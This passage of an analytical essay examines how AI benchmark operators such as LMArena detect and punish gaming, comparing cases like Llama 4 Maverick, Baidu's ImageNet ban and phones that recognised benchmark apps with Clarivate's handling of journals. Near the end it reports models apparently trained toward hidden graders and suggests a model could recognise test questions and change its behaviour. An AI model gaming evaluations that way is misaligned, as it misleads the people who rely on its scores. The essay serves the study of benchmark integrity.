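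Meta did not deny what it had done. A spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version. This is a fair response to a charge of secrecy but a weak one to a charge of misleading people, since Meta had used one model's score to advertise another. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been impressed by the second place, told the site that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that had earned it.

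Apart from the accusation about Arena, Meta faced a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on questions from fixed tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, called that "simply not true" and blamed the model's uneven performance on services that were still setting it up. The Arena battles could not have shown whether the rumour was true.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. He said the team had entered different models in different tests to raise its scores, which suggests the practice went beyond Arena. His account doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's, because a team can choose the best model for each test without training any of them on the answers.

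LeCun was a very senior insider but perhaps not a direct witness. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to found a company based on a different approach, and he regarded language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence. But his account agrees with Meta's own documentation on the main point.

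The consequences inside Meta seem to have been far more serious than anything LMArena did. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and that many people had left. Critics had also called Llama 4 a flop, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the benchmark results rather than the model itself.

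### The rules Arena wrote afterwards

Arena now has an explicit rule for cases like Maverick. The 30 April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a developer have a model ranked shortly before its public release only if visitors can already chat with it by name on the site and the developer meets three other conditions.

| What the developer must do | When Arena removes the model |
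|---|---|
| Confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release | The two turn out to differ |
| Promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score | The developer misses the deadline |
| Give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days | The developer ends access early |

In each case, the model stays off the leaderboard until Arena has re-evaluated it. The 30-day minimum also applies to ordinary model launches. Without it, a developer could launch an expensive version of a model to collect votes and publicity, then quietly withdraw it once interest had faded.

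In September 2025, Arena began labelling scores "preliminary" if they rely on votes from before a model's public release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in, but Arena does not say how many are enough. It addresses the part of a variant's lead that comes from luck. The model keeps its place in the ranking in the meantime, including during launch week. In this respect the label resembles Clarivate's expression of concern about a journal.

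Arena has tightened the policy since April. A model must now be available to the "global public", so a developer could not qualify by releasing it in only one country. The developer must also offer the model directly rather than through another company.

The April version also let developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) for the public models they entered. The current version omits that sentence. The same model can sound quite different with different instructions, so a developer that wrote special ones for Arena could truthfully confirm that its Arena and public models were identical while visitors voted on answers that ordinary users would never see.

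Arena still allows developers to test several private variants and withdraw the ones that do badly. Once it begins testing a public model, however, it publishes the score regardless of the result. These rules prevent a developer from advertising one model with another's score, but the developer can still choose the variant that scored best by luck or by pleasing voters, as long as it releases that variant.

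Removal is also a mild penalty. It applies to one model, leaves the developer free to enter others and lasts only until the operator runs a new evaluation. LMArena tested the public version of Maverick less than a week after promising to do so. By contrast, the publisher of a de-listed journal must normally wait two years before reapplying.

If the current rules had applied in April 2025, the ranking would have been much the same, with the experimental Maverick removed and the public version in 32nd place. But Meta would have had to sign a statement that its own documentation contradicted. That would have made it much harder to explain the affair as a difference of interpretation, which is probably the rule's main benefit.

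### Has Arena removed anyone?

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* contains well over a hundred entries from July 2025 to 26 October 2026. Nearly all announce new models or changes of method, and none records the removal of a model for breaking the rules.

Two entries from June 2026 record that Arena removed a model from a leaderboard. On 18 June it removed Muse Spark from the programming leaderboard without giving a reason, and nothing in the entry suggests a penalty. On 24 June it removed a preview version of Qwen3.7 Plus from the leaderboard for models that interpret images and added the finished version, evidently as a routine replacement.

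A developer may have lost a place without the changelog showing it, because Arena describes the changelog as a record of notable updates and lists retired models separately, on GitHub. Arena may retire a model for innocent reasons, such as the developer releasing a newer one or rivals being both cheaper and better. A list of retired models would help outsiders check enforcement only if it gave the reason for each removal. Clarivate's yearly list is more useful for this because it gives the offence and the main figures for every suppressed journal.

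Arena has also reset scores without removing any models. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's results on four leaderboards, using only votes cast since 1 July. Arena gave no reason in its entry on the change.

Most of the corrections in Arena's changelog concern votes. In July 2025, Arena strengthened a filter that limits how often the same popular question can count. This filter discards around 10% of votes. Arena also improved a filter for questions designed to make a model reveal its identity, which affects less than 4%. Since September 2025, it has discarded votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026, it began to count some votes cast partway through a conversation, and found that a model had an advantage when the earlier answers came from a model by the same developer. It now subtracts that advantage when calculating ratings.

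These corrections resemble Clarivate's exclusion of citations to and from retracted papers. The operator removes doubtful votes from everyone's score without having to accuse a developer. The corrections would not have helped with Maverick, because its voters were presumably sincere.

### Baidu's year out of ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly image-recognition contest run by researchers at Stanford, the University of North Carolina and the University of Michigan. In its best-known task, a program had to sort 100,000 photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers kept the correct answers on a test server, which scored the entries teams uploaded. A rule on the server's page limited participants to two submissions a week.

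The limit mattered because every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A team that can test many slightly different programs can pick the one that happens to do best. It can also use the scores to decide which methods to develop further, a choice it is supposed to make with its own training data. Arena allows the first practice with private variants, but it was an offence on ImageNet because the organisers had set a limit.

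On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) told participants that someone had recently alerted the organisers to a group that had used several accounts to get round the submission limit. It did not name the group. In a second notice on 2 June, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as a team from the Chinese internet company Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March.

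The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, told Baidu's team about them on 17 May and, after consulting senior researchers, gave it their decision on 22 May. They said that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Although this was a request, the organisers controlled the server, and the press reported it as a ban.

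In a message that the organisers published with their second notice, Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a "mistake". Baidu then held an inquiry, which concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company dismissed the leader, trained its staff and set up a scientific advisory board. Wu disputed this account in AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), where he called the cheating allegation baseless and said that management had requested the apology.

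Wu argued that the limit applied to each person, not each team, and that the team's paper had five authors. The table compares the two readings over the roughly 24 weeks that the organisers examined.

| | Per week | Over about 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit if it applied to the team | 2 | 48 |
| Limit if it applied to each of five authors | 10 | 240 |
| What the team submitted | More than 40 in the busiest five days | At least 200 |

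Wu's reading of the rule, ten submissions a week, would make the team's total acceptable but not its busiest week, and Wu admitted to AIwire that the team had exceeded ten a week twice. His reading also does not explain why five people needed at least 30 accounts. The wording on the server page could have been clearer, but a team that honestly believed it could make ten submissions a week would have had no reason to spread them across so many accounts.

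The benefit of the extra submissions is less clear. In May, Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft in February. Its lead over Google was 0.22 percentage points, or about 220 of the 100,000 photographs.

The formula for the best of several private variants gives a rough idea of how much of this could be luck. An error rate of 4.6% on 100,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 0.066 percentage points, and the multiplier for 200 attempts is about 2.75:

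$$2.75 \times 0.066 \approx 0.18 \text{ percentage points}$$

That is most of Baidu's lead, but the estimate assumes that 200 equally good programs made unrelated mistakes. Programs from a single team tend to misjudge the same photographs, so the gain from luck alone was probably much smaller. Using the test scores to choose methods could have added to the gain, by an amount that is hard to calculate.

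The organisers said that they had to stay neutral and could not work with any team to interpret or review its results. They considered it enough that Baidu had exceeded the submission limit. Clarivate reasons in a similar way when it suppresses a journal.

The penalty also resembled a suppression in its length and in the publication of the evidence, but it was much broader, as if Clarivate had suppressed all of a publisher's journals because of one editor. One team had broken the rule in one task, yet the organisers asked the whole company to stay out of all three, including those that involve locating objects in pictures. They explained that the tasks shared some data, so anything Baidu built on the tainted results could carry over to the others.

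The case for a one-year term is weaker for Baidu's ban than for a journal's suppression, because a journal's old self-citations stop counting after a year. Baidu's engineers would not forget what they had learned about the test photographs by any particular date, though that knowledge would lose most of its value as other teams improved. The ban was therefore more of a deterrent than a correction, and it kept the company out of at least one yearly contest.

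### Two cases from computer hardware

Makers of computer hardware also advertise benchmark scores. In one large case of distorted scores, the test operator left them in place with a warning, and in another the operator removed them.

SPEC, an industry consortium, publishes processor tests whose results manufacturers use to sell servers. Results on its SPEC CPU 2017 suite depend partly on the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. A good compiler speeds up many programs. In 2024, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had improperly used prior knowledge of one test's code and data to make "a transformation that has narrow applicability", which sped up the test but would do little for the programs that customers run.

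SPEC added a note to the SPEC CPU 2017 results affected by an Intel compiler optimisation but left them online. ServeTheHome reported that SPEC would no longer accept the optimisation. The site first counted more than 2,000 affected results (*Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*) and raised its estimate to more than 2,500 the next day (*Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*). Tom's Hardware reported more than 2,600 (*SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*).

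The effect on an overall score is smaller than the effect on the one test. The suite's integer score is the geometric mean of ten tests, so making one of them 50% faster raises the total by only about 4%:

$$1.5^{1/10} \approx 1.04$$

A difference of 4% can still decide which of two similar servers looks faster. Many of the results came from server manufacturers such as Dell, which had used Intel's compiler but not written it, so SPEC's note was fairer to them than excluding the results would have been. But the note appears under "Compiler Notes" on each result's page, so a buyer who sees only a chart in an advertisement will miss it. A hiring committee that looks only at a journal's impact factor will likewise miss an expression of concern about the journal.

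UL, a safety certification company that also owns the graphics test 3DMark, responded more firmly to Huawei in 2018 by delisting devices with inaccurate benchmark scores. *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks* (Frumusanu, 2018) explains how the technology site AnandTech uncovered the problem. That year's phones from Huawei and its Honor brand limited their power use to about 4 to 4.5 watts during demanding 3D work, which slowed them down. Huawei had exempted a list of benchmark apps from this limit.

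UL removed the affected models from its rankings after concluding from differences in the scores that the phones recognised 3DMark by its name rather than by the type of work in the test. Its rules for manufacturers require a device to run the benchmark like any other application, and allow a high-performance mode only if the user has to switch it on. Huawei promised to give its customers such a mode.

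The removal thus benefited the phones' owners, who would be able to use the full power that Huawei had reserved for benchmarks. Relations between the two companies also recovered quickly. In a joint announcement, UL commended Huawei for its decision and said it looked forward to working with the company on its next phone tests. A test operator needs manufacturers' cooperation and can learn a lot from their engineers, but depending on companies that it may have to penalise is awkward.

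The makers of 3DMark had already removed several Samsung and HTC devices in 2013, including the Galaxy Note 3 and the HTC One, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei P20 Pro and other models get delisted from benchmark app*. Those manufacturers had allegedly made their processors run at full speed whenever a benchmark app was open.

Arena's current rule would not catch this sort of gaming. The phone that UL tested was the same as the one in shops and behaved differently only during the test, whereas the Maverick on Arena was a different model from the one people could download. A developer could build a model that recognises Arena's questions and changes its style in response, release that same model, and truthfully confirm that the tested and released versions are identical.

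### Flags and changes of procedure

Operators with less evidence or fewer staff have relied on milder measures. The model-hosting company Hugging Face used to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored open-weight models on fixed tests. Users who suspected contamination could raise it in a public discussion, and Hugging Face could then flag the model and hide it from the default view, though users could still choose to display flagged models.

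A flag of this kind suits a leaderboard that almost anyone can enter, because the operator can act on a well-argued complaint from a stranger and easily reverse the decision if the complaint is wrong. But the flag applies to only one model, so a developer can carry on with another, and a hobbyist with no reputation to lose is barely penalised.

The most recent case involves *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a robotics benchmark in which evaluators in many places test control programs on real robots. This design avoids a fixed set of questions that a developer could memorise, but in June 2026 Pertsch, one of the benchmark's founders, announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026) that the maintainers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" over the previous few weeks. Pertsch said that members of the robotics community had reported part of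 this evidence and that the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark.

People outside the operator's organisation had supplied some of the evidence, as in the Maverick and Huawei cases. Clarivate also depends on outsiders to point out problems that its statistical tests miss, as with the International Journal of Surgery.

### Withdrawing the test instead of the competitor

When a test itself has become unreliable, penalising one developer would not repair it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted test that uses automatic checks to decide whether models have repaired real faults in open-source software. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did so because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

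The two faults distort scores in opposite directions. A model gets undeserved credit for reproducing a published repair from memory, but may get none for a valid repair that differs from it. A high score can even be suspicious if it includes passes on checks that a sensible programmer would fail, because the model may have memorised the original answers.

Faults like these would make it hard to single out an offender. The software and its fixes were public long before anyone turned them into a test, so a developer could easily have trained on them by accident. Removing the models with the clearest signs of contamination would also have favoured developers who were better at hiding it.

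Clarivate made a similar choice when it left mathematics off its list of highly cited researchers, and in both cases people with honest results lost the benefit of them. The loss probably hurts AI developers less, because they can run a new test on an existing model within days, while a mathematician may need years to build up another citation record.

However, OpenAI could not withdraw the test for everyone. It had helped prepare this version in 2024, but it was also a competitor, and other developers could still advertise their scores. A competitor may also be tempted to abandon a test when its rivals start to do better on it, which is a good reason for someone else to check the test's faults, even if they are real.

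Withdrawing a benchmark makes sense when a fault affects most of the models it ranks. It would have been a poor response to the Llama 4 Maverick case, because LMArena could correct the ranking by testing the model Meta had actually released.

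## Could gaming be detected from the scores, as it is from citations?

Clarivate measures how much a journal gains from citing itself by ranking it with and without its self-citations. To copy this test, a leaderboard operator would need to find the part of a model's score that the developer could have influenced, remove it and rank the models again. That part might be the score on published test questions, the votes cast before the model's release, or the verdicts of AI judges built by the same developer.

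### Public and held-out questions

An operator can look for gaming by publishing some of its questions, keeping the rest private, and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. A developer that trains a model on the published questions will raise its score on those, but should gain much less on the private ones. Some operators already have both kinds of question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) released about 20% of its 544 simple questions and kept the rest private. Scale Labs, which runs a set of AI leaderboards, combines private and open-source questions.

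Suppose an operator ranks 20 models on a public and a held-out set of questions, and one model comes second on the public set but ninth on the held-out set, a shift of seven places, or 35% of the list. In 2025 Clarivate suppressed two journals whose self-citations had shifted their rank by exactly 35%, so the model's result looks like strong evidence of gaming.

Clarivate counts a journal's citations, then recounts them with some left out. A leaderboard operator has to test the model again on different questions, and an honest model may score worse on them by chance.

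### How much of the shift could be luck?

If a model can answer a share $p$ of all the questions of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of $n$ of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a model that can answer 80%, on a test of 500 questions:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the public and held-out sets have 500 questions each, both scores contain an error of this size, and the difference between them has a larger one:

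$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Luck is more likely to cause a fall of seven places when the models' scores are close together. The table gives the chance that an honest model would fall that far, and the chance that at least one of 20 would.

| Gap between neighbouring models | Seven places in points | Chance for one model | Chance for at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
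| 0.25 points | 1.75 | 24% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 points | 3.5 | 8% | 82% |
| 1 point | 7 | 0.3% | 5% |

The last column matters most, because an operator would check every model on the list. If neighbouring models are half a point apart, a shift of 35% is almost no evidence of gaming. To keep the risk of accusing at least one of 20 honest models to 5%, the operator would have to ignore falls of less than about seven points. With 2,000 questions in each set instead of 500, it could act on falls of about 3.5 points.

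These figures are a little too pessimistic, because all the models answer the same questions. If the held-out questions happen to be hard, every model's score falls, and the operator can subtract the average fall. If half of the variance is shared between models, the standard error drops from 2.5 points to about 1.8.

A model in second place has probably had some good luck already, so it is more likely than most to fall on a new set of questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures this effect by repeatedly ranking models on random samples of a test's questions. On one leaderboard, the 80% intervals for the top two models both ran from first place to sixth, and 13 models had overlapping intervals. The leading group contained more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks in the study. Keeping the questions private does not remove the effect of chance.

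Humanity's First Exam is a real test of about this size, and its scores could provide only weak evidence about gaming. Its top five models answer between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly at the first attempt. With about 109 public questions and 435 private ones, the difference between a 97% model's public and private scores would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, nearly as wide as that range. The true error is probably larger, because the questions come in groups of four similar ones.

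### Votes before and after release

Arena has no answer key to hide, but it could compare a model's votes as an anonymous private variant with its votes after release. If the developer had picked a variant that scored well by chance, its rating should fall after release.

The fall would be hard to detect. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the difference between two such ratings has a standard error of about 8.9. A developer who picks the best of 27 identical variants gains about 13 points on average, which is only one and a half standard errors. Arena would need about 5,400 votes for each rating before a 13-point fall exceeded the usual 95% margin, and more if it checked many models.

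The comparison also would not reveal a variant that the developer chose because it pleased voters, since that advantage lasts. The comparison works best when the developer releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta did this with Llama 4 Maverick, whose fall of 30 places was far too large to be luck.

Arena already collects the necessary votes before it lifts its "preliminary" label. But its policy does not commit it to publishing the old and new ratings side by side. It shares the results of anonymous tests privately with the developer, so outsiders can't make the comparison themselves.

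### AI judges with and without the developer's own

If a panel of AI judges marks the answers, the operator can drop one developer's judge and recalculate the ranking from the other judges' verdicts. It should drop that judge for every model on the list, not only the developer's own, because judges differ in strictness and a model whose panel had lost its harshest judge would gain an unfair advantage.

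This comparison is the most like Clarivate's of the three. It removes only the suspect support and leaves the models' answers unchanged, so luck with the questions affects both rankings about equally.

A shift in rank is hard to explain. If a model falls from second to ninth when its developer's judge is removed, that judge may have been biased, or it may have correctly given high scores to good answers that the other judges underrated. Removing it also does nothing about preference leakage from the remaining judges. Since the operator chose the panel, a large shift would be a good reason to change the judges but a poor reason to punish the developer.

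### New versions of old tests

Most of the experimental evidence concerns test questions. In the best-known study, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues built GSM1k to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. Human annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model, and 1,205 remained after three rounds of review and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

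The researchers checked whether the two tests were equally hard. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new test was perhaps slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both tests.

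Some later models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. With more than 1,200 problems in each test, the standard error of the difference is at most about two points, so luck is unlikely to explain a fall that large. (The current version of the study gives the largest fall as 8%, though some papers, such as *LLM Olympiad* (2026), give it as 13%.) Nearly all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new test, as did several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The most advanced models of the time showed little or no fall.

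However, a fall in score is not enough to identify its cause. Models more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger falls, but there were exceptions. A version of Mistral trained to reason about mathematics had one of the largest falls but was not especially likely to reproduce the problems. The Llemma models' scores barely fell, although their developers had disclosed that the training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected similar training problems or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that the new problems might be harder in some way that nobody had thought to match.

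### Do the rankings change?

The closest equivalent to Clarivate's comparison of ranks is *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026). It ranks 47 public models on 3,691 test questions, once with the original wording and once rephrased. A model that has memorised the original text should lose more points from the rephrasing than one that works out the answers.

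The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places, or 6% of the list. The method can detect contamination, since models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated moved sharply when added. But one model trained on the rephrased questions moved three places in the opposite direction, so a developer that knew about the test could defeat it by training on rephrased questions too.

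A shift of 35% would be extraordinary by this standard. The result also shows that gaming can go undetected if we look only at ranks. If most developers train on the same leaked questions, their scores all rise and the order barely changes, just as a journal keeps its rank if it cites itself about as much as its neighbours do.

Some newer comparisons have found larger drops in scores. DeepSWE tests programming agents on 113 tasks, which Epoch AI says were written from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran two Chinese models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

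Falls of 13 and 16 points are too large to ignore, but the changes may have made the tasks harder. The comparison has no equivalent of GSM1k's timed human solvers to rule this out. The two models' scores fell by similar amounts and their order stayed the same, so a test based on rank would not have flagged either model.

Another approach is to compare whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' general ability from nine benchmarks that developers are known to optimise for, and again from ten that they are not known to optimise for. The difference between the two sets of estimates was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about the industry overall, but a few developers could easily game one or two tests without changing the result.

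### What honest models do

An operator also needs to know how much rankings change when nobody is cheating, which depends on how well the two sets of questions match.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public set and a held-out set, and its leaderboard uses the gap between them as a check for training on the public questions. Across 13 models, the two scores differed by at most 0.16 points, and the two rankings correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. A gap of several points in a future model would therefore stand out. The benchmark also has 672 questions in reserve to replace the held-out set if it leaks.

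*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, ranks models both on a public question-answering dataset alone and with internal datasets included. Between the two rankings, models moved by 4.2 places on average, and about 41% moved by five or more. Nobody has accused these models of gaming, and the internal datasets cover different material, which some models handle better than others. An operator that treated a shift of five or more places as suspicious would have had to investigate about two in five models.

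Competitors can also overfit to public questions by accident. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, shows entrants their scores on a public set of questions during a contest and picks the winners by their scores on a private set. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes this as a safeguard against overfitting.

In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one entrant recalls that the submission with the best public score, 0.856, scored only 0.832 on the private set. Another scored 0.860 on the private set but ranked near the middle on the public set. The entrant had only been trying different methods, as the contest allowed.

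Kaggle does not need to decide whether such a gap has an innocent cause, because the public score has no effect on the final result. Any operator with a good held-out test could also rank models on that test alone. It would then need the public scores only if it wanted to penalise someone.

But repeated scoring makes even a held-out test less reliable, a problem ImageNet addressed by limiting submissions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. A developer that had learned from those scores would do well on both the public and the private tasks, so the gap between its public and private scores would shrink.

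### Counting leaked questions as wrong

An operator doesn't need a second test if it can show which questions a model has memorised. Qin and colleagues looked for memorised questions in four base models, the raw language models from which developers make chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original.

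The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. By this rule, ERNIE had memorised 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Original rank | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | New rank |
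|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 1 | 68.6 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 2 | 75.0 | 3 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 3 | 78.6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 4 | 76.5 | 2 |

Marking leaked questions wrong uses the same arithmetic as Clarivate's subtraction of self-citations. Subtraction works for journals because each self-citation adds exactly one citation to the total. But a model might have answered a leaked question correctly anyway, so marking it wrong can lower the model's score by far more than the leak raised it.

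ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91% to 17% when the leaked questions count as wrong. Yet the published figures imply that it answered about 86% of the other questions correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the other questions are a fair comparison, the leak added about five points to its score, not 74. The effect could be larger, because ERNIE may have trained on those questions too without reciting them. The evidence that ERNIE deserves last place is therefore much weaker than the very strong evidence that its training data contained the test questions.

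### Contamination tests and their error rates

Few models recite test questions, so researchers have developed statistical tests for subtler signs of memorisation, usually in the probabilities a model assigns to each word. One of these, CoDeC, uses the fact that a model normally becomes more confident about a question after seeing another from the same dataset. If the model has already memorised the dataset, the extra example raises its confidence less and may even lower it. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions on which the model's confidence falls.

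Material published after a model's training data ends can be used to check this method, since the model cannot have memorised it. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) applied CoDeC to benchmarks with a new edition every year. For all six models, the median score was between 5 and 15 points lower for editions published after the model's training data ended. So the method detects something, at least on average.

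An operator that wants to penalise a developer needs to be right about one model and one test, which is much harder. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew what the training data contained. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. Some of the rest were inconclusive rather than wrong, but a publisher would not accept losing its journal's impact factor on evidence of this quality.

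Each method failed in its own way:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has never seen. It got 28 of 32 cases right under favourable conditions. On OLMo 2, a model with public training data, it reported nine cases of training on a benchmark, and six of them were false. The two sets of questions probably differed in style or difficulty, and the method mistook this for memorisation.
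- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates its own comparison text with a small language model. It got only 12 of 32 cases right with about as much text as a benchmark contains, but 23 of 32 with far more.
- CoDeC often gave similar scores to the part of a dataset that a model had trained on and the part it had not. It can suggest that a model knows a dataset, but not that it has seen the test questions.

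Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot replace open records of what went into the training data. For now, an operator could reasonably use them to decide which models to investigate, but not which to penalise.

### Why the evidence is weaker than for journals

Anyone who doubts a journal's suppression, including its publisher, can recount the citations. Each one appears in a published article and identifies the cited work, and Clarivate lets its subscribers see which articles contributed to an impact factor.

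The equivalent facts about an AI model are mostly secret. Developers rarely publish their training data, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that for closed models, whether that data overlaps with a test is often "unknown". Outsiders don't see the private variants that did badly on Arena, or the training runs a developer discarded because of a poor benchmark score. Even the record of public models has had gaps. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had silently retired 205 of 243 public models when its official list of retired models named only 47. Arena now says it lists every model it retires from battles.

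A held-out test also requires the operator to keep the questions secret, so if a developer disputes its score, the operator can't show it the questions without spoiling the test. GSM1k's creators dealt with this by promising to publish their problems by June 2025 at the latest. That eventually lets everyone check the results, but a developer penalised in 2024 could have waited a year to see the evidence.

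Clarivate also has many more cases to compare than a leaderboard operator does. Its average category has at least 89 journals, and the largest have hundreds. In a category of 200, the 5% of journals that shift most would be about ten journals. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the top 5% is a single model, and the operator can't tell whether it was gamed or is just the most unusual of the legitimate entries. Moving one place is also a shift of 5% on a list of 20, compared with 0.5% on a list of 200.

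Most journals in a category will still be there next year, so Clarivate can learn what is normal in a field and see whether a pattern continues. A leaderboard can change every month as developers replace their models, and a developer might stop selling a model before the operator has collected enough evidence against it.

### Specialists that look like cheats

Zootaxa's speciality made its citations look suspicious, and a model's speciality can do the same to its scores. Suppose a model answers 95% of programming questions correctly but only 70% of legal ones. If 60% of the public questions and 40% of the held-out questions are about programming, and the rest are legal, the model scores 85% on the public set and 80% on the held-out set, even if it saw none of the questions in advance.

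Differences of this kind are common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general factor accounts for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Much of the remainder follows a pattern of strengths and weaknesses typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Penalising Anthropic for this pattern would be unreasonable.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is a harder case. LatchBio, a company that runs biology benchmarks, reports in its post *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that K3 scores close to the best models on coding but about the same as an older Claude model on LatchBio's own tests. That gap may only mean that Moonshot concentrated on programming. But K3 also kept referring to a "grader" in its reasoning, even when there was none, and spent a lot of effort guessing what the test's author wanted. This suggests heavy training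 on automatically marked tasks, which is a normal way to train a model and doesn't require access to anyone's test.

The evidence against its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more specific. Qin and colleagues gave K3.1 Pro tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works at a computer's command line. According to an automatic judge, it mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden marking scheme on nine of 63 tasks, while K3 did so on one. When the researchers prompted K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on musical harmony, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, though the task had not mentioned any. Skill at harmony might explain one or two of these, since singers' ranges are fairly standard, but specialisation is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

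The operator can best protect specialist models by matching the old and new questions by subject, difficulty and format before it ranks anyone. A model that is good at programming should do about as well on new programming questions as on old ones, however bad it is at biology. The operator should also test its method on models that cannot have seen the questions, as the GSM1k team did. Even exact recitation can mislead. All four base models reproduced between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by one word, because a model given one sentence can often guess the other.

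### Should the thresholds be secret?

Clarivate keeps its cut-offs secret so that editors can't aim just below them. A developer would find it much harder to aim just below a leaderboard's threshold, so publishing the threshold would be of little help to developers as long as the held-out questions stay secret. An editor can calculate a journal's self-citation rate at any time and adjust it by asking for more or fewer references to the journal. A developer doesn't know the held-out questions or how its rivals will score on them, so it can only guess how far its model will fall. It could improve the guess by writing its own version of the held-out test, but the result would still have the sampling error of both tests.

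Secret thresholds would also do more harm on a leaderboard, because a publisher can check the figures behind a suppression but a developer facing both secret questions and a secret threshold could not. The developer would be unable to show that the operator had miscounted, that the two sets of questions were poorly matched, or that a rival with the same gap had not been penalised.

An operator should therefore keep the questions secret and publish the rule. A single threshold for every test would not work, because a fall of five points means much more on a test of 5,000 questions than on one of 500. *Benchmark Contamination* proposes a common procedure instead. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists what a good audit should record, including the kind of contamination it looked for, how the auditors calibrated their method and its false positive rate.

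For example, the rule could require a fall so large that, by chance alone, no more than one ranking in 20 would include a model that fell that far. It could then require a second fall on a reserve set like NitiBench+'s. A developer could challenge a decision without seeing the questions by asking an independent statistician to repeat the calculation.

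## Would removal from a leaderboard deter a model developer?

A penalty deters gaming if the expected loss is greater than the gain. Let $p$ be the chance of detection, $L$ the loss if the enforcer acts, and $G$ the gain from gaming. The condition is then:

$$p \times L > G$$

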